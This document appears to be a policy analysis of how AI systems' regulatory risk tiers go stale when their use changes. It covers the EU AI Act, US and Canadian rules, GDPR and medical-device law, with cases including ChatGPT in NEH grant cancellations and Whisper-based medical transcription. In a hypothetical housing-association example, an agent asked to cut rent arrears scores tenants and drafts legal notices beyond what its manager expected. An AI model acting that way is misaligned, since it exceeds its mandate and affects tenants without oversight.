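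One of them, Justin Fox, went back to grants that the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin its answer with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither official read the grant applications.

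The question was so broad that almost any mention of people or culture could produce a yes. ChatGPT linked DEI to a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and to a project on ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses. It also flagged a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, on the ground that the plan promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, without telling him that ChatGPT had written some of the reasons. McDonald asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. The two officials rejected his recommendation and put about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, sparing about 40.

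Officials cancelled about 97% of the grants, so ChatGPT's answers cannot have done much to determine which ones survived. McMahon lists ChatGPT among several selection methods, along with keyword searches and the mere fact that the Biden administration had made the award. She also suspects that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because the requests implied that DOGE wanted them. In the previous section's cases, people gave too much weight to a tool's advice, whereas these officials seem to have wanted grants to cancel, and ChatGPT gave them text for the column headed "DEI Rationale".

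McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government tried to blame ChatGPT for any discrimination, and McMahon compared this to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it". The agency has begun to restore the grants.

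The federal budget office's 2024 memo on AI, which M-25-21 replaced in the same week as the cancellations, had an upper risk tier for uses that affected people's rights. Whether that tier covered cancelling a research grant is debatable, and McMahon's account of the review doesn't mention anyone asking. Nobody had fixed a tier or a stated purpose for ChatGPT at the agency, so the case fails the first condition for use creep and is better described as a consequential use that nobody classified.

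The case also shows how hard such a use can be to detect. The government's first official record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The spreadsheets and testimony about ChatGPT came to light only after McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and it turned over about 3,700 further documents. Grantees who received the standard termination letter had no way of knowing that a chatbot had been involved.

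### Speech-to-text in medical records

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone can download. In its notes for developers, OpenAI advises against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where errors could have serious consequences.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that a medical transcription tool built on Whisper by the company Nabla had spread through American healthcare. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using it, and it had transcribed an estimated seven million visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language. The company told the reporters that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could not check it against the audio.

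The size of the problem is uncertain. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe about 13,000 short audio clips and found that roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these fabrications were potentially harmful. In one, Whisper added a passage about killing people to a speaker's remark about a boy and an umbrella.

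If a 15-minute consultation came to 90 clips, and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 60% of consultations would include some. Koenecke's study doesn't establish the rate in hospitals, however. Its clips came from interviews with people who had language disorders and a comparison group, and it used a 2023 version of Whisper. Nabla's version may do better or worse.

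This case resembles use creep because Nabla and the hospitals moved a general model, Whisper, into a field its developer had warned against. But they did so deliberately, and no AI risk tier applied to Whisper. Even today the tier of such a product is debatable. NHS England's April 2025 guidance indicates that software producing a plain transcript is probably not a medical device, while software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. A vendor could therefore turn its product into a medical device by adding a summary button, without changing the doctor's routine much.

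The warning had little chance of working. OpenAI addressed it to developers, and a doctor using another company's finished product has no reason to look up the notes for one of its components. OpenAI also had no practical way to enforce the warning on people who had downloaded the model.

### What staff report in surveys

Lawsuits and news investigations reveal individual uses, while surveys give a rough idea of how common they are.

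Doctors are the best-studied group of users. In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Blease and colleagues, 20% said they had ever used a chatbot or similar tool in any aspect of their clinical practice. Of the users who gave details, 29% had used one to write documents after appointments, such as letters, and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses (45 doctors, or about 4.5% of the whole sample). When the researchers repeated the survey with 1,005 doctors in January 2025, the share of users had risen to 25%. A larger 2025 survey by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the doctors' professional body found that 28% of 2,108 general practitioners used AI at work.

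The first survey cannot show whether doctors progressed from letters to diagnosis, because the researchers asked each doctor only once. A doctor who ticked both boxes might have started with either. The rise from 20% to 25% is larger than chance would usually produce in random samples of that size, but both surveys drew on doctors registered with an online network, and those who responded may be unusually interested in AI.

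Evidence about judges is weaker. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, reported in 2024 that 44% of 563 respondents in 96 countries had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or given training. The respondents included judges, prosecutors and lawyers, and the question covered anything from translating an email to drafting a ruling.

In October 2025 Senator Charles Grassley published letters from the federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, who had each withdrawn an error-filled order that summer. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. In a survey that spring, either judge could honestly have answered that he did not use AI to decide cases.

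Resume Builder, which sells help with CVs, surveyed 1,342 US managers in June 2025 and reported that about 60% used AI to make decisions about the people they manage. Among users, 78% had consulted it on raises, 66% on layoffs and 64% on dismissals, and more than one in five often let it make the final decision without human input. The company benefits from publicity about AI and jobs, and the managers came from an online panel that people join to take surveys. A manager counted as using AI for dismissals may have asked ChatGPT whom to dismiss, or only asked it to tidy the wording of a dismissal letter.

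When 45 doctors say they have asked a chatbot for possible diagnoses, that is good evidence that some doctors use general-purpose tools in making clinical judgments. Their reports are a poor guide to how often this happens or whether the answers changed treatment, because people seldom keep count and may not notice the influence. The experiments on automated advice found that some people followed recommendations they considered poor.

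People may also have reasons to hide how they use AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees admitted to concealing their use of AI in some way. Someone who has pasted patient notes into a chatbot against the rules might conceal that from a survey too. Managers might instead exaggerate their use to seem up to date. Studies of chat logs, which the section on monitoring covers, avoid both problems but have other gaps.

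### Agents that enter a sensitive field

In the cases so far, a person chose to give the assistant a medical conversation or a grant description. But an AI agent can end up working in a sensitive field without anyone making that choice, as the agent that ranked applicants for warehouse jobs did in the earlier example. Schnurr warns that this can happen when a provider gives a general-purpose assistant the ability to plan and operate other software, and a company then connects the assistant to its information systems.

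Suppose a housing association asks an agent to reduce rent arrears. The agent reads the tenants' accounts and emails, sorts the tenants by how likely they are to pay, offers some of them instalment plans and drafts legal notices to the rest. The manager expected reminder letters, but the agent has judged each tenant's ability and willingness to pay. According to DLA Piper, this is how the Commission's draft defines creditworthiness. The Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

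It is hard to say who set that purpose. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, but the housing association wanted to collect rent. The Commission would judge an agent's linked actions as a whole, but only if they "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose", so the intended purpose still matters. The US test is better in principle because it depends on what the output is used for. But a federal agency has to classify a new use before it begins, which is hard to do when nobody planned the use.

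The provider-based reading has an advantage here. If the vendor sold the agent as suitable for any business task, paragraph 12 could place it in the high-risk tier regardless of what the manager intended. The vendor might answer that it never saw the tenants' accounts.

Both examples are hypothetical, and no court has applied the Act to a case like either of them. In the housing case, a person decided to give the agent access to the tenants' accounts and permission to send letters. That may have been the last point at which anyone could have asked about the agent's risk tier, since the agent took every later step itself.

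## Why the tier often stays the same when the use changes

Nobody at the housing association decided that its agent should judge tenants' creditworthiness, so nothing prompted anyone to ask whether its risk tier was still right. Critics of risk-based rules often call such tiers "static", by which they may mean that the list of high-risk uses is slow to change, or that a system's label stays the same after people start to use the system differently. Use creep is mostly a problem with labels, but the list matters when staff start using a system in a field that lawmakers did not foresee.

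### Changing the list of high-risk uses

Under Article 7 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can add uses to Annex III, or modify those already there, by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation the Commission adopts itself. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, from its online edition of the Act, gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused reported harm, whether the people affected can opt out, and how easily someone could reverse the result.

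The European Commission's *Article 112* also requires the Commission to check once a year whether the list needs amending. The Commission reviews the eight areas separately, by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. It cannot add an area by delegated act, so adding a ninth would require new legislation.

The first yearly review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on a public consultation, databases of AI incidents and the views of member states. Many governments saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought changes premature, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the Commission had not finished its guidance. The Commission set a demanding threshold for future changes, requiring a demonstrable risk comparable to those already on the list, not just technological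 novelty or public concern. Even if the review had found a clear gap, the Commission could not have amended the list before 2 December 2027, when Article 7 begins to apply.

Amending the list of high-risk uses is slow, but a faster process would not have helped with the HR assistant from the earlier example, because sorting job applicants has been on the list from the start. The firm's label went out of date because the recruiters' work changed. A longer list would help in other cases. For example, if landlords used a general-purpose assistant to choose between tenants on grounds other than credit, that use would probably match nothing on the current list.

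### The argument that labels do not follow use

The case that a low label tends to persist has four steps:

1. Someone sets the tier before anyone uses the system, on the basis of a stated purpose.
2. People can change the use without changing the software or stating a new purpose.
3. Most duties to keep watching a system apply only if it is already in a high tier.
4. Anyone who reports a change of use may bring heavy duties on themselves or their employer.

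If all four steps are true, a low tier stays in place unless someone acts against their own interest. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* supports the second step, arguing that a low-risk system can become high-risk without any technical change because incentives or compliance strategies shift, and that firms learn to design systems around regulatory categories. The paper offers reasoning but no data, so the argument depends on what the rules require.

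### A purpose stated before launch

Tiers start from a forecast of use in the EU, the US federal government and Canada. A European provider states its product's purpose more than once, though, because the AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales materials and public statements, which vendors keep producing for as long as they sell the product. If a vendor sells an assistant as a writing aid in 2028 and advertises it for shortlisting candidates in 2029, it has changed the intended purpose and must classify the product again. It has no such duty merely because customers start using the product differently.

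Providers that rely on the exemption for minor tasks must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, explain that lawmakers kept it but made it simpler. Providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where it is available.

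An entry still gives the system's intended purpose and the exemption condition the provider relies on, and the provider must keep it up to date. A journalist could compare the registered purpose with the product's current advertising, but only authorities can demand the full assessment, so the journalist would have to get the provider's reasoning some other way. The database will not cover customers' internal labels, such as the IT department's inventory entry for the HR assistant, or systems whose providers found no match with the list.

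So the first step holds in all three jurisdictions, though a European provider has to revisit the tier when its own description changes.

### A new use of unchanged software

EU law covers a change of use that involves no new code. Article 25(1)(c) applies to an AI system, including a general-purpose one, that is on the market and "has not been classified as high-risk". A deployer or other third party that modifies such a system's intended purpose, so that it becomes high-risk, counts as its provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. Schnurr stresses that the new purpose is the legal trigger, whether or not anyone has altered the system technically. A company that connects a chat system to its recruiting software to rank applicants clearly meets this test.

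The Act's wording is harder to apply to everyday habits. Article 25 names deployers among those who can modify a system's intended purpose, so an employer must be able to give a system a new purpose of its own. But the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider writes, which, read literally, means an employer can never modify it. Lawyers can therefore disagree about what an employer has to do to change the purpose.

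On a broad reading, the assistant's purpose changes when the employer's staff use it for a task on the high-risk list. This reading protects job applicants equally well whether the employer planned the use or drifted into it. But the Act also has a separate category of foreseeable misuse. If every misuse of this kind gave the system a new purpose, each one would also create a new provider, and it is hard to see why lawmakers would have kept foreseeable misuse separate from a change of purpose.

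On a narrow reading, the purpose changes only if the employer makes a deliberate choice, such as instructing its staff or writing a prompt template. This reading preserves the distinction between misuse and a new purpose, but it rewards employers who never write anything down. A sensible middle position would count a practice as a new purpose once managers know about it and rely on it.

The European Commission has promised to settle some of this in separate guidelines on Article 25. Its draft guidelines on high-risk classification leave the details to those guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the texts the Commission plans for 2026, along with guidelines on substantial modification.

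In practice, an AI system's recorded tier stays the same by default when an employer changes the system's use. Under Article 25, however, the employer's legal position can change on the day it changes the purpose, even though its inventory, its contract and its staff's understanding stay as they were.

### Who has to keep watching

A recorded tier would be updated quickly if someone had to compare it with the system's actual use. In the EU, the duties closest to this apply to high-risk systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers of these systems should plan monitoring after sale. Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor how they operate and tell the provider about risks. Some must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and update the assessment when circumstances change. None of these duties applies to a system labelled low-risk,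 so nobody has to monitor the uses most likely to have changed unnoticed.

In 2026, lawmakers weakened the one staff-training duty that covers every tier. Employers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms. The measures should take account of the context in which people will use the system. A course could therefore teach recruiters which requests would make an assistant high-risk, but the Act does not require this.

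Vendors also have little duty to check how customers use their systems. Schnurr finds that the Act leaves open whether a provider must monitor customers to detect a change of purpose. Whoever changes the purpose does not appear to have a direct duty to notify the original provider. A vendor may also have a reason to avoid finding out, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat foreseeability as evidence of what a provider intended. If a vendor saw in its logs that customers were screening CVs, it would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

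#### What authorities can do

Under Article 80, national authorities can reopen a provider's classification. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*, an authority that has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it. If the evaluation confirms this, the provider must bring the system into compliance by a deadline and correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. Providers face fines if they miss the deadline or if they called the system exempt to escape the high-risk requirements.

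Article 80 deals better with misclassification than with use creep. The fine for evasion depends on why the provider chose the label, so it does not cover an honest provider whose customers later changed how they used the system. The procedure covers only systems whose providers relied on the exemption. Authorities are to plan their checks with the help of the EU database, which describes systems' purposes but not how customers use them. A general-purpose assistant whose provider never thought it matched the Annex III list is outside the procedure, though an authority could still investigate it under the Act's other enforcement powers. Article 80 applies from August 2026, but the classification rules it enforces do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027.

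#### Canada

Canada's directive requires continued monitoring at all four impact levels, which makes it the best counterexample to the claim that only high tiers carry this duty. A federal department must monitor a system's outcomes and review and update its Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule, so even a Level I system is reviewed when nobody suspects a problem. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes. A change of scope triggers this duty even if the software stays the same.

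However, an assistant that a department bought only to draft letters falls outside the directive, so it has no assessment to update. Once an official starts using it to weigh applications, the department should carry out a first assessment before the system goes into production, but staff are already using it. The directive works best when a system moves from one kind of decision to another.

#### The United States

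US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, including those that are not high-impact, at least once a year. This gives them a regular chance to check whether each entry is still accurate. Memo M-25-21 also classifies each use separately, so an agency doesn't have to decide whose purpose determines the classification.

The memo's most direct rule on changed circumstances concerns waivers. If an agency's chief AI officer has waived a minimum practice for a high-impact use, the officer must reassess the waiver when the conditions or context of use change significantly. Such changes matter for any AI use, but the rule applies only to uses the agency has already rated high-impact. For other uses, the agency relies on its yearly inventory, and the office that compiles it may know only what other offices report.

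#### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever the AI system's tier. An organisation that collected data for one purpose generally may not use it for an incompatible one, and must tell people before using their data for a further purpose. If the processing is likely to create a high risk to people, the organisation must assess the impact beforehand and review whether the processing still matches that assessment, at least when the risk changes.

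These rules follow actual use more closely than the AI Act does. They apply to the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in the HR example is the employer, regardless of what the vendor wrote. But the purpose limit applies to the data and not the tool. Applicants send in CVs so that an employer can choose among them, and an employer that has a chatbot choose is still using the CVs for that purpose. The limit would be more useful if the firm used CVs collected for hiring to decide whom to dismiss. In the HR example, the duty to review the impact assessment is the stronger check, provided that the firm made one.

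Together, these rules weaken the third step for Canadian departments and for organisations that handle personal data in Europe. That step holds best for a private employer's low-tier assistant under the AI Act.

### The cost of reporting a change

Suppose an HR manager realises that recruiters are interviewing whomever the assistant picks. If the manager reports this, the legal department may conclude that the firm now has a provider's duties for software it did not build.

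Once Article 25(1)(c) applies, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system, though its position towards other customers stays the same. It must give the new provider the documentation needed to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added these details and made breaches of the duty subject to the Act's fines.

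But a vendor that "has clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one owes none of this help. This gives a vendor that does not want to enter the hiring market a second reason to exclude hiring in all its materials, besides keeping the product out of the high tier. Schnurr asks what form this restriction should take and whether the vendor must back it up with technical safeguards. He notes that Article 25(4), which requires suppliers and makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give each other, contains no similar opt-out, so a vendor that has opted out of the first duty might still owe help under that paragraph.

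A firm's incentive to stay silent depends on how likely a penalty is. Suppose a firm with an annual turnover of €20 million would have to spend €150,000 to become a compliant provider. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, which here is €600,000. On money alone, staying silent costs less on average if the chance of the maximum fine is below 25%. For a large firm facing the full €15 million, the break-even chance is 1%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the break-even chance of a fine would usually be higher. Because no one has a duty to look for the change, a firm might reasonably guess that its actual chance of a fine is well below that.

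This calculation leaves out the easiest response, which is to stop the new use. A firm that catches the practice early can tell recruiters to read the CVs themselves. It then has no high-risk system to bring into compliance, although an authority could still ask about the preceding months. The duties apply even if nobody reports the new use, because they follow from the new purpose. So the fourth step holds for a firm that wants to keep the new use, but much less for one that would give it up, which has good reason to encourage staff to speak early.

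The US rules make reporting a high-impact use less burdensome in one respect, because an agency that does so can ask its own chief AI officer for a waiver. EU rules give private employers no comparable option.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), systems on the market or in service before the high-risk rules take effect are generally covered by the Act only after "significant changes in their designs". The article does not mention changes of use.

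The Act's original recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to significant changes in "design or intended purpose". It equates these in substance with substantial modification, which includes a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. On that reading, a new use alone would bring an older system under the rules.

The wording of the article is the stronger evidence, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the provision it explains. Lawmakers could easily have added purpose to Article 111(2) when they rewrote it in 2026, but they kept the reference to design. The new recital also mentions only design, and the Commission's draft guidelines repeat the wording.

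The consequences depend on when the system became high-risk:

- **A high-risk tool gets a second high-risk use.** A retailer bought an applicant-ranking tool in 2026 and uses it unaltered to rank staff for promotion from 2028. Read literally, Article 111(2) leaves the tool outside the Act, even though the new use affects a different group of people.
- **The creep finishes before the rules apply.** Recruiters who already take their shortlists from an assistant in 2027 can argue that their firm had a high-risk system in service before the deadline. If that is right, the practice can continue indefinitely without the high-risk checks, as long as the design does not change significantly.
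- **The creep happens after the rules apply.** An assistant was on the market in 2026 as a low-risk product, and recruiters start to take shortlists from it in 2028. The better view is that the exception doesn't help the firm, because there was no high-risk system to protect when the rules took effect, and Article 25 makes the firm the provider of one in 2028. The firm could reply that the product is old and its design is the same.

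Article 111(2) appears not to cover a change of use alone, most clearly for tools that were already high-risk. It has a narrower effect on tools first rated low-risk, but there it favours firms whose staff were early to use them for consequential decisions.

The protection also extends to later sales. Under the European Union's recital, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling others without new obligations while the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy an unassessed hiring tool in 2029. General-purpose assistants may lose the protection sooner, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a major replacement could count as a significant change in design. A vendor might then lose the protection by improving its product, while a customer could keep it after switching from using the tool for job adverts to using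 it for shortlists.

### The case for stable tiers

Some of this rigidity is deliberate. The EU AI Act's original recital justifies the treatment of older systems by citing legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. A hospital that buys a system needs to know which duties come with it, and a vendor should not have to reclassify its product everywhere because one customer misused it. Article 25 accommodates this by moving the duties to whoever changed the purpose, and only for that specific system.

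Another reason is the staff time that reviews take. Suppose a large firm records 300 AI uses and spends two hours reviewing each one every quarter. That takes 2,400 hours a year, more than one full-time job, and most of the reviews would confirm that nothing important had changed. Schnurr raises the same concern on a larger scale, worrying that a low threshold would turn ordinary employers into providers.

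The most practical argument for keeping the tier fixed is that developers improve AI systems constantly, and they might delay fixes to avoid the paperwork if each improvement reopened the tier. The Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems plan certain changes in the original conformity assessment, and those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. EU product guidance similarly lets manufacturers avoid repeating tests on parts that a modification does not affect. Schnurr recommends generally leaving routine updates alone, possibly with a periodic check on their combined effect.

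His hospital example shows what that approach can miss. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses the estimate to decide how easily a ward alarm should go off. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for older patients. The alarm now receives scores distributed differently from those its vendor tested it on, so it may perform worse even though the alarm itself has not changed. This is not use creep, because both systems are already high-risk, but the combination can become more dangerous while each system's paperwork is still correct.

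Tiers that are easy to reopen could also move down. Organisations have more reason to contest a high tier than a low one, as the 46 exemptions at Homeland Security suggest, and frequent reviews would give them more chances to do so.

These arguments are stronger against reopening a tier whenever the software changes than against reopening it when the use changes. An employer that has decided to rank applicants by machine cannot complain of legal uncertainty about its own decision, and bug fixes would not be delayed if only a change of use reopened the tier. The concern about cost has more weight when the use changes without the employer deciding to change it, because someone would have to look for the change before anyone could report it.

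### The HR assistant under these rules

The outcome of the HR story under the AI Act depends on the year, so suppose it starts in January 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. The firm is a private employer in the EU, and its vendor has excluded hiring as a use in all its materials.

In March, when staff use the assistant to polish job adverts, the low tier is right and nobody has a duty to do anything more. In June, when they paste in CVs for summaries, the firm starts to process applicants' personal data with a new tool. It should consider whether the GDPR requires an impact assessment, which could be the first time it formally asks what HR is doing. It is unclear whether the firm has also changed the assistant's purpose under Article 25 of the AI Act.

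By December the recruiters interview the twelve people the assistant selects. On the broad and middle readings of Article 25, the firm is now the provider of a high-risk system. On the narrow reading it may not be, because no one gave an instruction. Under Article 25(2), the vendor does not have to help the firm comply, because the vendor clearly excluded hiring. Realistically, the firm has to end the practice or buy a tool that its maker has assessed for recruitment.

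Data protection law separately protects the other 68 applicants. The GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect people, and its recitals give online recruitment without human involvement as an example. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide. An employer that opens only the CVs its assistant selects would struggle to show that a person decided on the other 68. This protection does not depend on the firm's inventory entry or the vendor's label.

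Gradual use by staff still leaves several matters unsettled:

- **The date.** The firm may have become a provider in June, September or December, and its duties and possible fines depend on which. No event marks the day.
- **Whose conduct counts.** A recruiter who takes a shortlist from the assistant may be acting for the firm or breaking its rules. The Act does not say how much managers have to know before a habit becomes the firm's purpose.
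- **A vendor that got its own label wrong.** Suppose the vendor had marketed the assistant for everything, so that it was high-risk from the start and the firm looked like an ordinary deployer. Article 25(1)(c) applies to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", and this vendor never classified its product that way, so an authority might still treat the firm as a provider.
- **Who investigates.** If the vendor also built the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the vendor's compliance, while a national authority supervises the employer. A national inspector who suspects that the vendor is at fault has to ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

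A US federal agency in the same position would have fewer doubts about when to classify the ranking, because it would have to do so before the ranking began. It would still depend on someone in HR realising that a new use had begun.

| Regime | What reopens the tier | Who must notice | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, list of high-risk uses | A delegated act by the Commission, which reviews the list yearly | The Commission | None |
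| EU AI Act, change of purpose (Article 25) | A new purpose that makes the system high-risk | Whoever changed the purpose, with no duty to monitor low-tier use | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a provider's duties |
| EU AI Act, exempted systems (Article 80) | An evaluation that finds the system high-risk | The supervising authority | Compulsory correction; fines for missing the deadline or classifying to evade the rules |
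| EU AI Act, older systems (Article 111) | A significant change in design; a new use alone probably does not count | The provider | The Act's usual fines, once it applies |
| Canadian directive | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | The department | Internal government measures, no fines |
| US memo M-25-21 | A new use; for waivers, a significant change in conditions or context | The agency and its chief AI officer | The agency must stop a high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver; no fines |
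| GDPR (no tiers, but a similar effect) | An incompatible new purpose, or a change in risk that requires a review of the impact assessment | The organisation that decides how to use the data | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for breaching the purpose limit; up to €10 million or 2% for impact assessment failures |

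## Events that should reopen a classification

Under the EU's AI Act, an employer's low-tier assistant can keep its tier for years because nobody has a duty to look at it again. A reclassification trigger creates that duty. It obliges someone to decide the tier again, though they may well decide to leave it where it is. Triggers fall into four families:

- An event trigger fires when something specific changes. The system might get a new purpose, a new population, a new source of data or a new group of users, or someone might connect it to another system or make a new claim for it in marketing.
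- A threshold trigger fires when a number crosses a line set in advance, such as the cases handled per month or the share in which reviewers agree with the system.
- A date trigger fires on schedule, whether or not anything seems to have changed.
- A complaint or incident trigger fires when someone reports an error, an injury or a decision they can't explain.

To judge a trigger, an organisation should ask whether anyone can observe the condition, who has the power to act on it, how easily people can avoid it, and how burdensome false alarms are, meaning reviews that leave the tier unchanged.

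### Which events leave a record

| Event | Example | Who could notice | How people miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New purpose | Staff use a writing aid to compare job applicants | The staff and their manager | They still think of it as writing help |
| New population | Doctors use a tool for adults on children | The doctors | The screen and login stay the same |
| New data source | HR feeds attendance records into a hiring tool | Whoever grants access to the records | Staff paste the data in by hand |
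| New user group | HR gets licences for an engineering tool | The IT department | Everyone had a licence from the start |
| New connection | A firm links a chat system to its recruiting software | The IT department | Staff copy text between two windows |
| New marketing claim | A vendor advertises the assistant for shortlisting | Anyone who reads the advert | Sales staff make the claim in private |

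A change of purpose matters most for the risk tier and is the hardest event to observe. New connections and licences usually need an administrator's approval, so an IT department can make a review part of that approval. But they don't reliably show that the purpose has changed. Connecting an assistant to the office calendar would trigger an unnecessary review, while a recruiter could paste 80 CVs into it without triggering one.

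### Marketing claims and medical note-takers

Under UK medical device rules, much can depend on a marketing claim. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) covers NHS England guidance that treated AI note-takers that summarise as probable devices. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, took a more lenient view. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises the consultation for a clinician to check.

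Two products in the MHRA's examples only summarise consultations, but one is a medical device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The other, without that claim, is not a device. In another example, a note-taker is a device because it offers optional "insights" that include possible diagnoses, despite an on-screen warning that they do not replace traditional methods.

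Medical devices also have their own risk tiers. If an AI note-taker gives decisive information for a diagnosis, such as a disease probability that doctors will rely on to choose treatment, the MHRA would put it in Class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body.

The MHRA expects makers to consider the device rules again whenever they change their product. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to have a process for checking whether a change in functionality alters a product's regulatory status. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, asks hospital boards to secure contractual rights to manage such changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

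A public claim is easy to observe, and checking a false alarm takes little more than the time to read a web page. A maker can avoid the trigger by choosing its words carefully, as long as the design doesn't contradict them. Neither trigger would fire if users found a new use for the product while the maker's claims and the product's functions stayed the same. For example, a doctor might type a request for likely diagnoses into a free-text box that the maker provided for formatting notes. NHS England warns about this and requires suppliers on its register to build in safeguards, but the MHRA does not treat misuse by itself as a new intended purpose.

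### Evidence beyond the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more freedom to look beyond what a maker writes. Its regulations base a product's intended use on the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, which the agency can infer from their statements, the product's design or how they distribute it.

In 2025 the FDA applied this test to Whoop, a company that sells fitness wristbands. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature gave wearers a daily blood pressure estimate. Whoop called it a wellness feature, and US law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. In a warning letter that July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA concluded that the feature was an unauthorised medical device. It cited Whoop's website, which promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and a gauge that marked readings green, yellow or orange. Whoop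 had added disclaimers, but the FDA had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their high blood pressure and took this as a sign that the disclaimers did not work.

In this case customers' behaviour counted as evidence about a product's legal category, whereas the AI Act's definition of intended purpose depends only on what the provider says. The FDA's approach also has limits. Under its regulation since 2021, a firm does not intend a new use of an authorised device merely because it knows that health professionals use the device that way.

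In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products, which Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes as a departure from the agency's 2025 position on blood pressure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a low-risk wearable may now report blood pressure for wellness purposes if its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat disease or to replace an authorised device. The wearable must not prompt specific clinical action, and the maker must validate any values that look like clinical ones.

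Whoop kept the feature on sale throughout and changed both the product and its labelling. In June 2026 the FDA closed the case. The closing letter, reprinted in SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, covers only the feature "as modified" and gives the company a contact for questions about future changes. Because the product and the guidance both changed, nobody can tell whether the warning alone would have been enough. The case also suggests adding rule changes to the list of events, since they can make a classification out of date.

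That January, the FDA also revised its guidance on software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a 2016 law that took some of this software out of the device category. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition, but it has not said when a decision is time-critical. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency is now more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, but not if the software predicts a time-critical event.

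Suppose doctors read a risk score on their morning round, and nurses later start to treat it as an emergency alarm. The use has become time-critical, although the code is the same. The maker's intention would still matter in law, but a hospital that wanted to reopen the classification would in practice have to decide for itself what "time-critical" means.

#### Changes approved in advance

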